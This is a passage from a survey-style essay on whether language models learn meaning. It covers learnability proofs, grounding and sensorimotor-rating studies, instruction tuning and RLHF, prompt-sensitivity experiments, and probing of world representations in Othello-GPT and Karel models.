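This method fails when an expression can change its value, as variables do in programs and pronouns do in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number $m$, which may be infinite. Each program contains a visible number $n$ and checks whether $n < m$. The learner has to find out for which $n$ this check has the same value as "True". Suppose it has asked about every $n$ up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. Then $m$ could be infinite, and the answer will always be yes, or it could be 1,001, and the answer will be no from 1,001 on. Asking about more numbers only raises the smallest finite $m$ that is still possible. The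 learner has to stop asking at some point, so it will always get some language in the family wrong.

The proof treats a single error as failure and requires infinitely many possible numbers. If $n$ has a known upper limit, the learner can find the relevant threshold quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Sight and touch wouldn't help with the original problem either, unless they revealed $m$. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect English to be harder than code. Their theorem shows that true assertions aren't always enough to learn meaning, but it doesn't establish how much a fallible learner can learn from ordinary text.

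Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested this on real networks in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They trained a small model in the style of GPT-2 on about 819 million lines of logic such as $(T \land F) = (F \lor F)$, where T means true, F means false, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". No line gave the value of a formula outright, since T and F never stood alone on either side of the equals sign. The researchers then used a probe to predict from the model's activations whether two new formulas had the same value. It was right 98.8 percent of the time, but did no better than chance on an untrained network. When the researchers changed the language so that a symbol's value could depend on the symbols around it, the same kind of probe reached only 79.9 percent. Accuracy fell to chance when the training data lacked trivial lines of the form $a = a$, presumably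 because nothing else showed the network what the equals sign does.

English prose contains few equations but may carry a weaker signal of the same kind. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "The fern and the cactus died" entails "The fern died". A considerate writer doesn't tell readers what they already know, so the second sentence should be rare after the first. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that if all writers followed such principles, a perfect language model's probabilities could be used to work out which sentences entail which. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the idea on real models and natural sentences. A similar test detected entailment well above chance, so real text does carry information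 about it, but the test worked in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The theory had not allowed for how much people repeat themselves.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on a link to objects. People can think about things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion, and even things that can't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine. Even "postage stamp" isn't tied to a particular kind of object. A country could make its stamps out of glass or track them entirely online, and people would still recognise them as stamps because they are bought to have letters delivered.

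On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to concepts like payment, letter and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill compare it to the physical law $f = m \cdot a$. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining them, and people can think meaningfully about it even if they don't know what force ultimately is.

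Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others. On this view, the octopus has an incomplete concept of a coconut because it doesn't know what one looks like, much as people had an incomplete concept of water before chemists found out that it was H₂O. Bender and Koller would agree that the octopus can't find the coconut. The disagreement over whether the octopus has part of the meaning or none is largely about how to use the word "meaning".

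Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains clues to conceptual roles because human concepts produced it, just as the moon's path contains clues to the gravity that shapes it. Whether a model has picked up these roles depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Researchers can test this, but they can't settle it from the training objective alone.

However, the relations between words don't settle what the words refer to. If every compass word moved round by a quarter turn, so that "north" meant east and "east" meant south, "north" would still be the opposite of "south" and all the other relations would survive too. A learner that knew only these relations couldn't tell which way north is. One example would help a lot. A lost hiker who learns which way is north immediately knows where south is.

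Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, used this idea to test GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models, all trained only on text. They represented directions as grids of zeros with a single 1, so a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". They represented colours as RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue as three numbers. The prompt contained labelled examples of some words, such as "north" and "east", and the model had to label examples of others, such as "south". For colours, the labelled examples were mostly shades of red, and the model might then have to name navy blue.

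GPT-3 could have memorised colour codes from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick repeated the test in rotated worlds, where each word had a new position but the relations among the words were intact. In random worlds they shuffled the words, which destroyed the relations. GPT-3 named this share of the new examples correctly on its first answer:

| | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the words of the domain |
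|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial words | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | below 1% |

The smaller models mostly did no better than chance on directions. GPT-3 was often wrong too, even though the scoring accepted loose answers such as "red" for "deep tuscan red". But it did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, and much worse in the random world, so memorised codes can't explain most of its success. It had learned how the words relate to one another, and could use a few examples to map those relations onto new positions. That fits Piantadosi and Hill's account, but it also shows that relations alone are limited, because GPT-3 accepted false compass directions as readily as real ones. The worlds in this experiment were also made of text, so GPT-3 could connect "navy blue" to three numbers without having seen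 the colour.

### Models and human ratings

Psychologists have asked thousands of people how strongly they experience the things that words stand for. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, put the same questions to four models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0. They compared answers for about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales cover qualities that aren't tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six cover the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five measure how much people use their hands, feet, mouth, head or torso in experiencing the thing. At first the models responded that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how people experience each word instead.

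They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. The models reached this level in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales (four models on seven scales), but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six successes on the senses and movement were GPT-4's. A model could fail this test and still come close to human ratings. When the researchers averaged over people and runs, GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the use of hands and arms.

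Xu and colleagues also compared how the ratings arrange words relative to one another. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is nearer to noodles overall because they taste and look more alike. By this measure, the two OpenAI models matched people slightly less well on the senses than on the general scales, and much less well on movement. The Google models were about equally poor at both. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom write about the movements involved in everyday things, or that such knowledge may depend on having a body. The ratings don't show whether the gap comes from the text available or from a limit of text itself.

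Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to close the gap by training GPT-4o-mini on human ratings. The match between its arrangement of English words and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings also raised it, to 0.577, so the model had done more than memorise scores for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match for movement in English also improved, from 0.105 to 0.345. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings produced much smaller gains.

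In this training, the model received numerical ratings from people who can smell and touch, but it could do neither itself. It may have learned to use information already in its pretraining text, or it may have learned something new about bodies from the ratings. Either way, the result doesn't contradict Bender and Koller, because ratings contain more information than the form of the words does.

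Ratings also make the task easier by naming the feature to be judged. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) instead asked 21 models to come up with four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensing and moving, emotions and inner states, social matters, and mere word associations. They then compared how often models and people used each category for each noun. The best model's answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with people's, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment with 236 abstract words, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91.

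The models produced more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. An AI model sorted the answers, but the correlations changed very little when people re-sorted those of three leading models. A more serious weakness is that the first experiment took its human answers from a study of German words, while the models worked with English translations. The second experiment, which used different words and categories, makes it unlikely that translation explains the whole gap.

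The same models did far better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 named features, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best correlation was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. Models can report much of what people associate with a word but tend not to include it unless asked, which is a problem for requests that depend on that background. The study doesn't isolate the effect of learning from text, since many of these models also trained on images, and post-training may have taught them to answer in a more bookish way than people do.

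### Whether pictures help

Xu and colleagues found signs that training on images brings models closer to people. They compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had not. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely tied to vision, such as how easily people can picture something. The strength of a scale's tie to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across the 18 scales, but only 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of images because the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways.

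Comparing models is fairer when one is built directly on the other. For *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a situation, such as whether the elbows are higher or lower than the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back, or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Across four such pairs, the models with added vision beat their text-only counterparts by an average of only 2.32 percentage points. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69 percent, while people scored 86 percent. Models did worst on questions about sight, especially those that involved mentally rotating shapes or picturing the body.

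Newer models may well score higher, but the small difference within the pairs is consistent with the training experiments in which images hardly changed a model's performance on text. It is also consistent with the study of GPT-4o-mini, a model that accepts images. Before the extra training, its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings. Pictures give a model something to connect its words to, but the model may not use what it has learned from them when answering a question in text.

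### What people born blind know

People who have never seen still talk about colours and what animals look like, and much of what they know about both must come from language. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier studies found that people born with little or no sight understand and respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a review of research on language and perception, report that people born blind agree with sighted people on most aspects of animals' appearance but differ on the animals' colour. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kim and others in which blind participants had considerable trouble sorting animals by colour.

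This may be because shape, size and texture are easier to infer than color. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can conclude that it has wings and feathers, but not whether it is black or white. A text-only model could make the same inference. Language can evidently convey a great deal about things a listener has never perceived, which counts against the claim that every word needs its own link to the senses.

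But a blind person is a poor stand-in for a language model. Someone who can't see a fern can feel its leaves and the wet soil, and will have learned many words from people handling the same objects. Yang and colleagues make this point as well. The research on blindness shows that people can do without one sense if they have the others, but no comparable group has learned language without any senses.

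### How a network ties a word to a scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked inside small networks to see how they connect words with what is happening around a speaker. They trained the networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about the scene, such as a child taking a book from its mother. Each word had two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so at the start of training the "book" in the notes and the "book" in speech were no more related in the network than any other two tokens.

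In one test, the notes mention that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured how unexpected the spoken word "book" was as the next token. This quantity, called surprisal, is $s = -\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the network gives the word. They compared it with the surprisal of "book" when the notes mention a toy instead:

$$G = s(\text{book}_{\text{speech}} \mid \text{toy}_{\text{scene}}) - s(\text{book}_{\text{speech}} \mid \text{book}_{\text{scene}})$$

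A positive $G$ means that the right object in the scene makes the right word more likely. The researchers averaged $G$ over 100 nouns, each in 10 contexts and with the 99 other nouns as wrong objects. In transformers, $G$ grew steadily during training. At first, $G$ was largest for words whose two tokens often appeared near each other in the training text, but this relationship weakened while $G$ kept growing. The networks had therefore learned more than which tokens go together.

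The connection depended on a few attention heads, the components within each attention layer that work independently of one another. In a 12-layer network, about seven heads, mostly around layers 7 and 8, carried information from the object in the notes to the position just before the spoken word. When the researchers switched these heads off, average surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62. If surprisal was measured with the natural logarithm, as is usual, the right word typically became less than half as probable. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, left surprisal at 4.76.

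"Grounding" in this experiment means that a token for speech depends causally on the matching token for the scene. That is less than Harnad asked for, because the notes are symbols too, and the researchers grant that this version can be seen as a study of how symbols become connected. They therefore repeated it with photographs and conversations about them, which comes closer to Harnad's proposal. A separate network that had learned only from images turned the photographs into numbers. Switching off the heads that linked the object in the picture to the word again made the word harder to predict. Surprisal rose from 7.69 to 8.96, compared with 8.11 when random heads were switched off.

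Bender and Koller could accept all of this, because their argument is about text with no link to a scene, and here the training data supplied the link. The experiment also shows that training a network to predict the next token is enough for the connecting heads to form. Similar heads in an assistant could carry information from a photograph of the bathroom to the word "orchid" in its answer, even if the photograph showed someone else's bathroom.

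## 2020–2023: how models came to follow instructions, and whether they read them

A network that has only learned to predict text may be able to write a story but still not write one on request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of GPT-3 failing to do what a prompt asked. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, one about a child with an imaginary friend. When asked what a list in a piece of computer code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice answers, labelled A to D, and chose none of them.

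Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, but the continuations are reasonable predictions. Many web pages consist of writing exercises or exam questions, where a question is more likely to be followed by another question than by an answer. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 looks for a pattern, as if the prompt came from a random web page.

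### Steering by example

Users got around this by writing the start of a document whose likeliest continuation was the answer they wanted. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested three ways to do this. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt contains several, typically 10 to 100. A plant owner in 2020 might have typed three old notes to house-sitters, each followed by a sensible list of chores, and then the new note and the heading "Chores" for the model to continue. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they help only while they are in the context.

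On a trivia test, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent of the questions correctly with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with several. Across many tests, larger models tended to gain more from examples than smaller ones. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples or recognised one from pretraining.

### Training on instructions

In 2021, two groups trained models to work from the instruction alone. For *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and judging the tone of reviews. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that put the task into words and filled them with items from the dataset. One training example has the input "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and the output "Le chien court." Training makes the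 output more probable after the input. This is still next-token prediction, but on text in which an answer always follows the request.

Wei and colleagues tested whether this instruction tuning carried over to new kinds of task by sorting the datasets into 12 types and leaving each type out of training when they tested on it. The resulting model, FLAN, had 137 billion parameters and beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. But instruction tuning did little for tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence, which a base model does anyway, and it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new types of task.

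In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues got similar results from a much smaller model, T0. They invited other researchers to contribute prompts in varied styles, and 36 people did. T0 was about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size but matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets from task types T0 hadn't trained on. The developers took no position on why prompts help, because there was already some doubt that the prompts' meaning mattered.

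### Training on preferences

FLAN and T0 learned mostly from academic exercises with answers that a computer can check. But open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of the prompts from OpenAI's customers, and classification and question answering only about 18 percent. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3 on customers' prompts and on people's judgments of the answers to create InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in January 2022.

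About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts from customers and to some of their own, about 13,000 prompts in all, and GPT-3 trained on these as in instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs in which one answer beats another. A second network, the reward model, learned from these pairs to give each answer a score $r$. For a single pair, its training minimises

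$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model has predicted this preference with a probability of 88 percent, and the loss is only 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the weights much more strongly.

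In the last step, the model answered 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to increase

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the current model gives to its answer $y$, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the model from the first step gives to it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The second term penalizes answers that the earlier model would rarely have written. Without this penalty, the model might drift towards strange text that happens to score highly.

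The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Other contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The training used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data used in pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) therefore suggests that the training mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

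The contractors had to guess what each customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. They usually knew nothing about the customer's situation, so a contractor ranking answers to the note about the plants would have known no more about the plastic orchid than the model did. InstructGPT also tended to accept a request's assumptions, even false ones. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false assumptions.

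### Misleading prompts

A model can do what an instruction asks without using the instruction, because the rest of the prompt may reveal the task. Webson and Pavlick (2021) examined this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* with an entailment test, in which the model receives two sentences and must answer yes or no to whether the second follows from the first. In one pair, the first sentence states that nobody has yet found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and the second that somebody has, so the right answer is no.

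Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompts for this task. Some asked the right question, such as whether we are "justified in saying that" the second sentence is true. Others asked a wrong question, such as whether the text was sports news. A third group put an irrelevant remark between the two sentences, for example that a soup stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil in it for more than a few seconds. The last group contained only the two sentences.

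The models, which included GPT-3 and T0, received up to 256 solved examples with the same kind of prompt. All of them learned about as fast with the irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, was right 78 percent of the time without any examples, both when the prompt contained the right question and when it contained a question about whether the text was grammatically correct. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that correctly answered the grammar question would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7 percent.

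A good score is therefore poor evidence that a model has understood its instruction. One explanation is that two sentences followed by a choice between yes and no already look like a comparison task, and T0 had trained on similar tasks, such as recognising paraphrases. But the models did not ignore the prompts completely, because they did far worse when given only the two sentences. They were also very sensitive to the answer words. After 32 examples, one small model scored 22.2 percentage points lower when it had to answer "no" if the second sentence followed from the first and "yes" if it didn't.

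The study also contains evidence that larger models with more training make more use of a prompt's content. Without examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 model did no better with proper instructions than with misleading or irrelevant ones. The 11-billion-parameter model did better with proper instructions than with irrelevant remarks or the most misleading questions. T0++, which is the same size but trained on more datasets, did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other group of prompts, despite its high score on the question about grammar.

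### Examples with random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) examined what models get from the worked examples in a few-shot prompt, such as a film review labelled "positive". If models learn the task from these pairs of text and label, wrong labels should ruin their performance. Min and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-3, 16 examples per prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, performance typically fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. The models still did better than with no examples.

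Other changes hurt performance much more. Replacing the example texts, such as reviews, with unrelated sentences from another source usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Leaving out either the labels or the texts removed most of the benefit of the examples. The models apparently used the examples to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and their format. They must have learned from pretraining that "positive" goes with praise.

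Random labels are a mild test, because with only two labels, about half of the random ones are correct. Min and colleagues also tried only wrong labels, which lowered one model's classification performance by nearly 10 points but had little effect on some others. They mention a later study by Kim and others in which reversing the labels substantially hurt performance. The experiment shows that models can often perform a familiar task without correct pairs, but it doesn't show that they can't learn from correct pairs.

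### Task definitions without the task

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) applied a similar test to instruction tuning. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on 756 tasks with written definitions and tested it on 119 others. They cut each definition down to the list of permitted answers for classification tasks, and deleted the definition for most other tasks. The model did almost as well as one given the full definitions.

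Kung and Peng then compared the model with a program that picks one of the permitted answers at random, which got 42.6 percent of the classification items right. Before instruction tuning, the model got 12.78 percent right, mainly because only 27 percent of its answers were in the required form. Training on one item per task raised that share to 97 percent and accuracy to 43 percent, about the same as the random program. Almost all of the early improvement could therefore have come from learning the required form. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52 percent, which is more than random guessing can explain.

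The model trained with stripped definitions could still work out the task from two correct examples in its prompts, so the result doesn't show that it could do without a description. In a separate experiment, Kung and Peng put wrong examples in the test prompts, and scores fell. Wei and colleagues had obtained a different result with FLAN. They trained some versions of it on bare pairs such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court.", and others on pairs preceded only by the name of the dataset. When tested with instructions, these versions did substantially worse than FLAN. FLAN was nearly 180 times as large as Kung and Peng's model and had no examples in its prompts.

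Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a wide variety of requests. When they removed the definitions from its test prompts, its classification score fell only from 45.1 to 41.7. On writing tasks, its score for overlap with a reference answer fell from 44.4 to 34.8. A list of permitted answers often shows what a classification task is, but writing tasks have no such list, so Alpaca must have been using the definitions for those.

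### Answers without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) went further by leaving the instructions out of training. They trained Llama 2, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,030 good answers with each request left blank. The training data might contain a tiramisu recipe, for example, but not the request for one. The researchers then gave the model ordinary requests, and another language model compared its answers with those of a Llama 2 trained on both requests and answers. The model trained on answers alone won 43.3 percent of these comparisons, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The base model without this extra training won 2.4 percent.

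To explain this, Hewitt and colleagues measured the probabilities the base model assigned to different answers. After a request, it gave the matching answer a higher probability than a good answer to some other request 80.4 percent of the time. After normal instruction tuning, the figure was 77.4 percent. The base model thus already usually favored the matching answer over other answers, but it gave an even higher probability to text that wasn't an answer. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it might continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". Training on answers makes such text less probable, so the tiramisu recipe can become the most probable continuation.

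Even training on poems alone made the model write recipes and biographies when asked, and it won 22.9 percent of its comparisons. Training on chess games didn't help, and the resulting model won 2.1 percent. Hewitt and colleagues also adjusted the base model's output, without training it further, using three rules they wrote by hand. The rules made the text more likely to end as it got longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules, the base model won 24.4 percent.

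Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instructions with answers, which would make these results less surprising. But the researchers got nearly the same result for answers alone, 43.7 percent, with OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included any. Ordinary web text also contains many requests with answers. T0's developers pointed out that websites listing trivia questions with their solutions provide training data for question answering. On this evidence, pretraining supplies most of a model's ability to match an answer to a request. Post-training gets the model to answer, and InstructGPT's post-training also taught it which of several possible answers people prefer.

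### Newer models

A fairer test of whether a model reads its instruction changes only the instruction and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, using OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For example, the input might be an animal's name, which doesn't show whether the instruction asks for the animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. On most tasks, most of the models gave the right kind of answer more than half of the time, though the answer wasn't always correct. The researchers also found that base models already represent the task internally but need instruction tuning to make full use of that representation.

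Made-up words make it even harder for models to rely on familiar patterns. In *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Rably, Inat Aphone* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025), models play a text game in which they move household objects between rooms. In one version, the instructions define "to aphon" as to place something somewhere, and the command for putting the book on the shelf is "aphon decte on stord". In the hardest version, all the rooms, objects, actions and conditions have invented names, and the model has to work out what they mean from the game's responses.

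Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, won 15 of the 16 hardest games. GPT-4o won 7, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters won 2, and DeepSeek-V3 won none. Pretraining can't have taught Claude what "aphon" means, so it must have learned this from its context. Jordan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Shi and others that flipped the labels on the examples in a prompt. Smaller models kept to the labels' usual meanings, while larger models adopted the new meanings.

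The early finding that a prompt's meaning hardly matters therefore doesn't hold for stronger models, which can follow even unfamiliar instructions. The OLMo-2 results fit well with Hewitt and colleagues' conclusion about pretraining. Webson and Pavlick's warning still applies, because a good answer to a common request is weak evidence that the model read it closely. An assistant that recommends watering the fern every few days may have read all of the owner's note, or may only have recognised a typical question about houseplants. A test can distinguish the two only if the typical answer is wrong, as in the question about the car wash.

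## 2022–2026: whether models represent the situation a text describes

A "world representation" is an internal state of a model from which an observer could recover the situation a text describes. Following instructions well doesn't show that a model has one. Some of the clearest evidence for such states comes from networks trained on board games, because a simple program can compute the true position after any list of moves and check a probe's output against it.

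### Othello without a board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game.

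Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer with eight layers, only to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5, and each of the 60 playable squares had its own token. The network never received a board, the rules or the colours of the discs, and the tokens don't show that B4 is next to C4. On new games, its most probable move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. When the researchers removed every game that opened on C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

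The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent they got wrong on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are very small neural networks, got 11.3 percent wrong after the first layer and between 1.7 and 4.6 percent wrong from the fourth layer on. They got about 26 percent wrong on the untrained network, so the probes weren't working out the board by themselves.

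To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations partway through a game until the probe read a different state for one occupied square. If the network picks its moves from an internal board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. The researchers took as many of its top predictions as that board had legal moves, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network scored against the same boards. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not occur in any legal game, and the edit still reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No training game could have contained such a board, so the network must have applied something like the rules to it.

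### Mine or yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. Othello-GPT represents whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. It doesn't need to represent which discs are black, because it predicts both players' moves and the same rule applies to both. A disc that stays black for several moves therefore alternates between "mine" and "yours". To identify black discs, a probe would have to combine these labels with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do because it computes only a weighted sum. When the researchers trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy reached about 99 percent in the middle layers.

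The new code also made editing much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, the researchers added a single list of numbers from the probe to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the earlier method. They could also remove a disc from the internal board, with an average of 0.02 errors.

Other researchers have confirmed and extended the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a network with one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once, such as standard Othello and a version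 in which trapped discs disappear. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probe, so the network represented both boards in largely the same way.

The network's moves also depend on something other than its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may be able to find them with a shortcut. Editing the board still changed the moves at this stage, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a shortcut.

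In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied single neurons, the network's smallest units, and found that short rules about the board could predict the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. One such neuron might activate whenever a particular diagonal makes a move legal. Switching off the neurons for one pattern lowered the move's probability nearly twice as much in positions where that pattern made the move legal as in positions where another pattern did. It rarely eliminated the move, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

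### How much the list of moves gives away

Someone who never flips a disc can still get most of an Othello board right by remembering who played where. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far this goes. In this reanalysis from October 2026, he trained classifiers on facts that require no flipping, such as whether anyone has played on a square, which player did and how long ago. They were right about 80 percent of squares, compared with 46 percent for always guessing the most common state. Garg uses this score as a floor and calculates how much of the remaining distance a probe covers:

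$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is 1 in Othello, because the moves completely determine the board. A probe that does no better than the floor has a $U$ of 0.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 74% | 80% | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | nonlinear | 89% | 80% | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | linear | 99% | 81% | 0.92 |

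The linear probe for black and white thus found nothing beyond what the list of moves already shows. The nonlinear probe looks weaker here than it did in 2022, but Garg trained his probes on much less data. The 98.3 percent accuracy that Li and colleagues reached at their best layer would give a $U$ of about 0.91. The results still support the claim that Othello-GPT tracks the board, and the "mine or yours" code is the strongest evidence for it.

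### Programs that move a robot

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a language model on programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. These programs are more like instructions than a list of squares is. Each training text contains five pairs of 8 × 8 grids, which show the world before and after a program runs, followed by the program's 6 to 10 commands. The model learns to predict the program from the grids, but the texts never show the robot's position between commands.

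MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* reports that a language model trained to write programs to control a robot got them right 92.4 percent of the time by the end of training. While the model wrote a program, a probe could read from its activations how each command moved the robot. The probe became more accurate as the model's programs improved.

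But the activations might have contained only the commands, and the probe itself might have learned to work out the robot's movements from them. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands meant, for example making "up" mean "down". They left the model unchanged and trained a new probe to read the movements under the new meanings. The new probe should do as well as the original if the probes were interpreting the commands themselves, but worse if they were reading movements the model had already computed from the original meanings.

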